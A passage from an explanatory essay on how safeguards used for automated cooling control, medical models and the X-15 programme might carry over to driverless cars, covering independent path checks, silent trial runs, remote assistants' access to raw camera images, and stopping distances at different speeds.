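Several of these precautions would work in cars. A separate program can check each planned path against fixed limits, as the local control system does in a data centre. A company can run its software silently in each new city and look for basic changes like those that made the kidney model fail. Engineers can also adapt the sensitivity tests by moving a simulated pedestrian half a metre closer to the road and checking that the planned speed falls.

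The X-15 accident also suggests that people supervising a car from a distance need information that doesn't depend on the software's interpretation. After the accident, NASA added an attitude and heading display to the control room. A remote assistant could likewise see the raw camera images as well as the software's list of detected objects. In the Cruise crash, a camera showed the woman's legs while the software failed to track her.

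The main difficulty for a driverless car is how little time it has to act. The cooling system makes a decision every five minutes, and a car at 40 mph travels more than three miles in that time. Doctors can order another test before treating a patient, but a driverless car may have to brake before it can get a better view. A remote assistant usually cannot help in time either.

A driverless car's backup can usually only stop the car or drive it a short distance, whereas conventional cooling control or ordinary hospital care can take over the whole job for weeks. The cooling controller also tried uncertain actions within its limits to learn from them, which a car can't safely do in traffic.

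Companies can partly create these missing conditions by choosing where their cars drive and how fast. A car needs about 36 metres to stop from 40 mph but only about 4 metres from 10 mph, so a slow shuttle on a private site can usually stop and wait for help, as a robot arm can.
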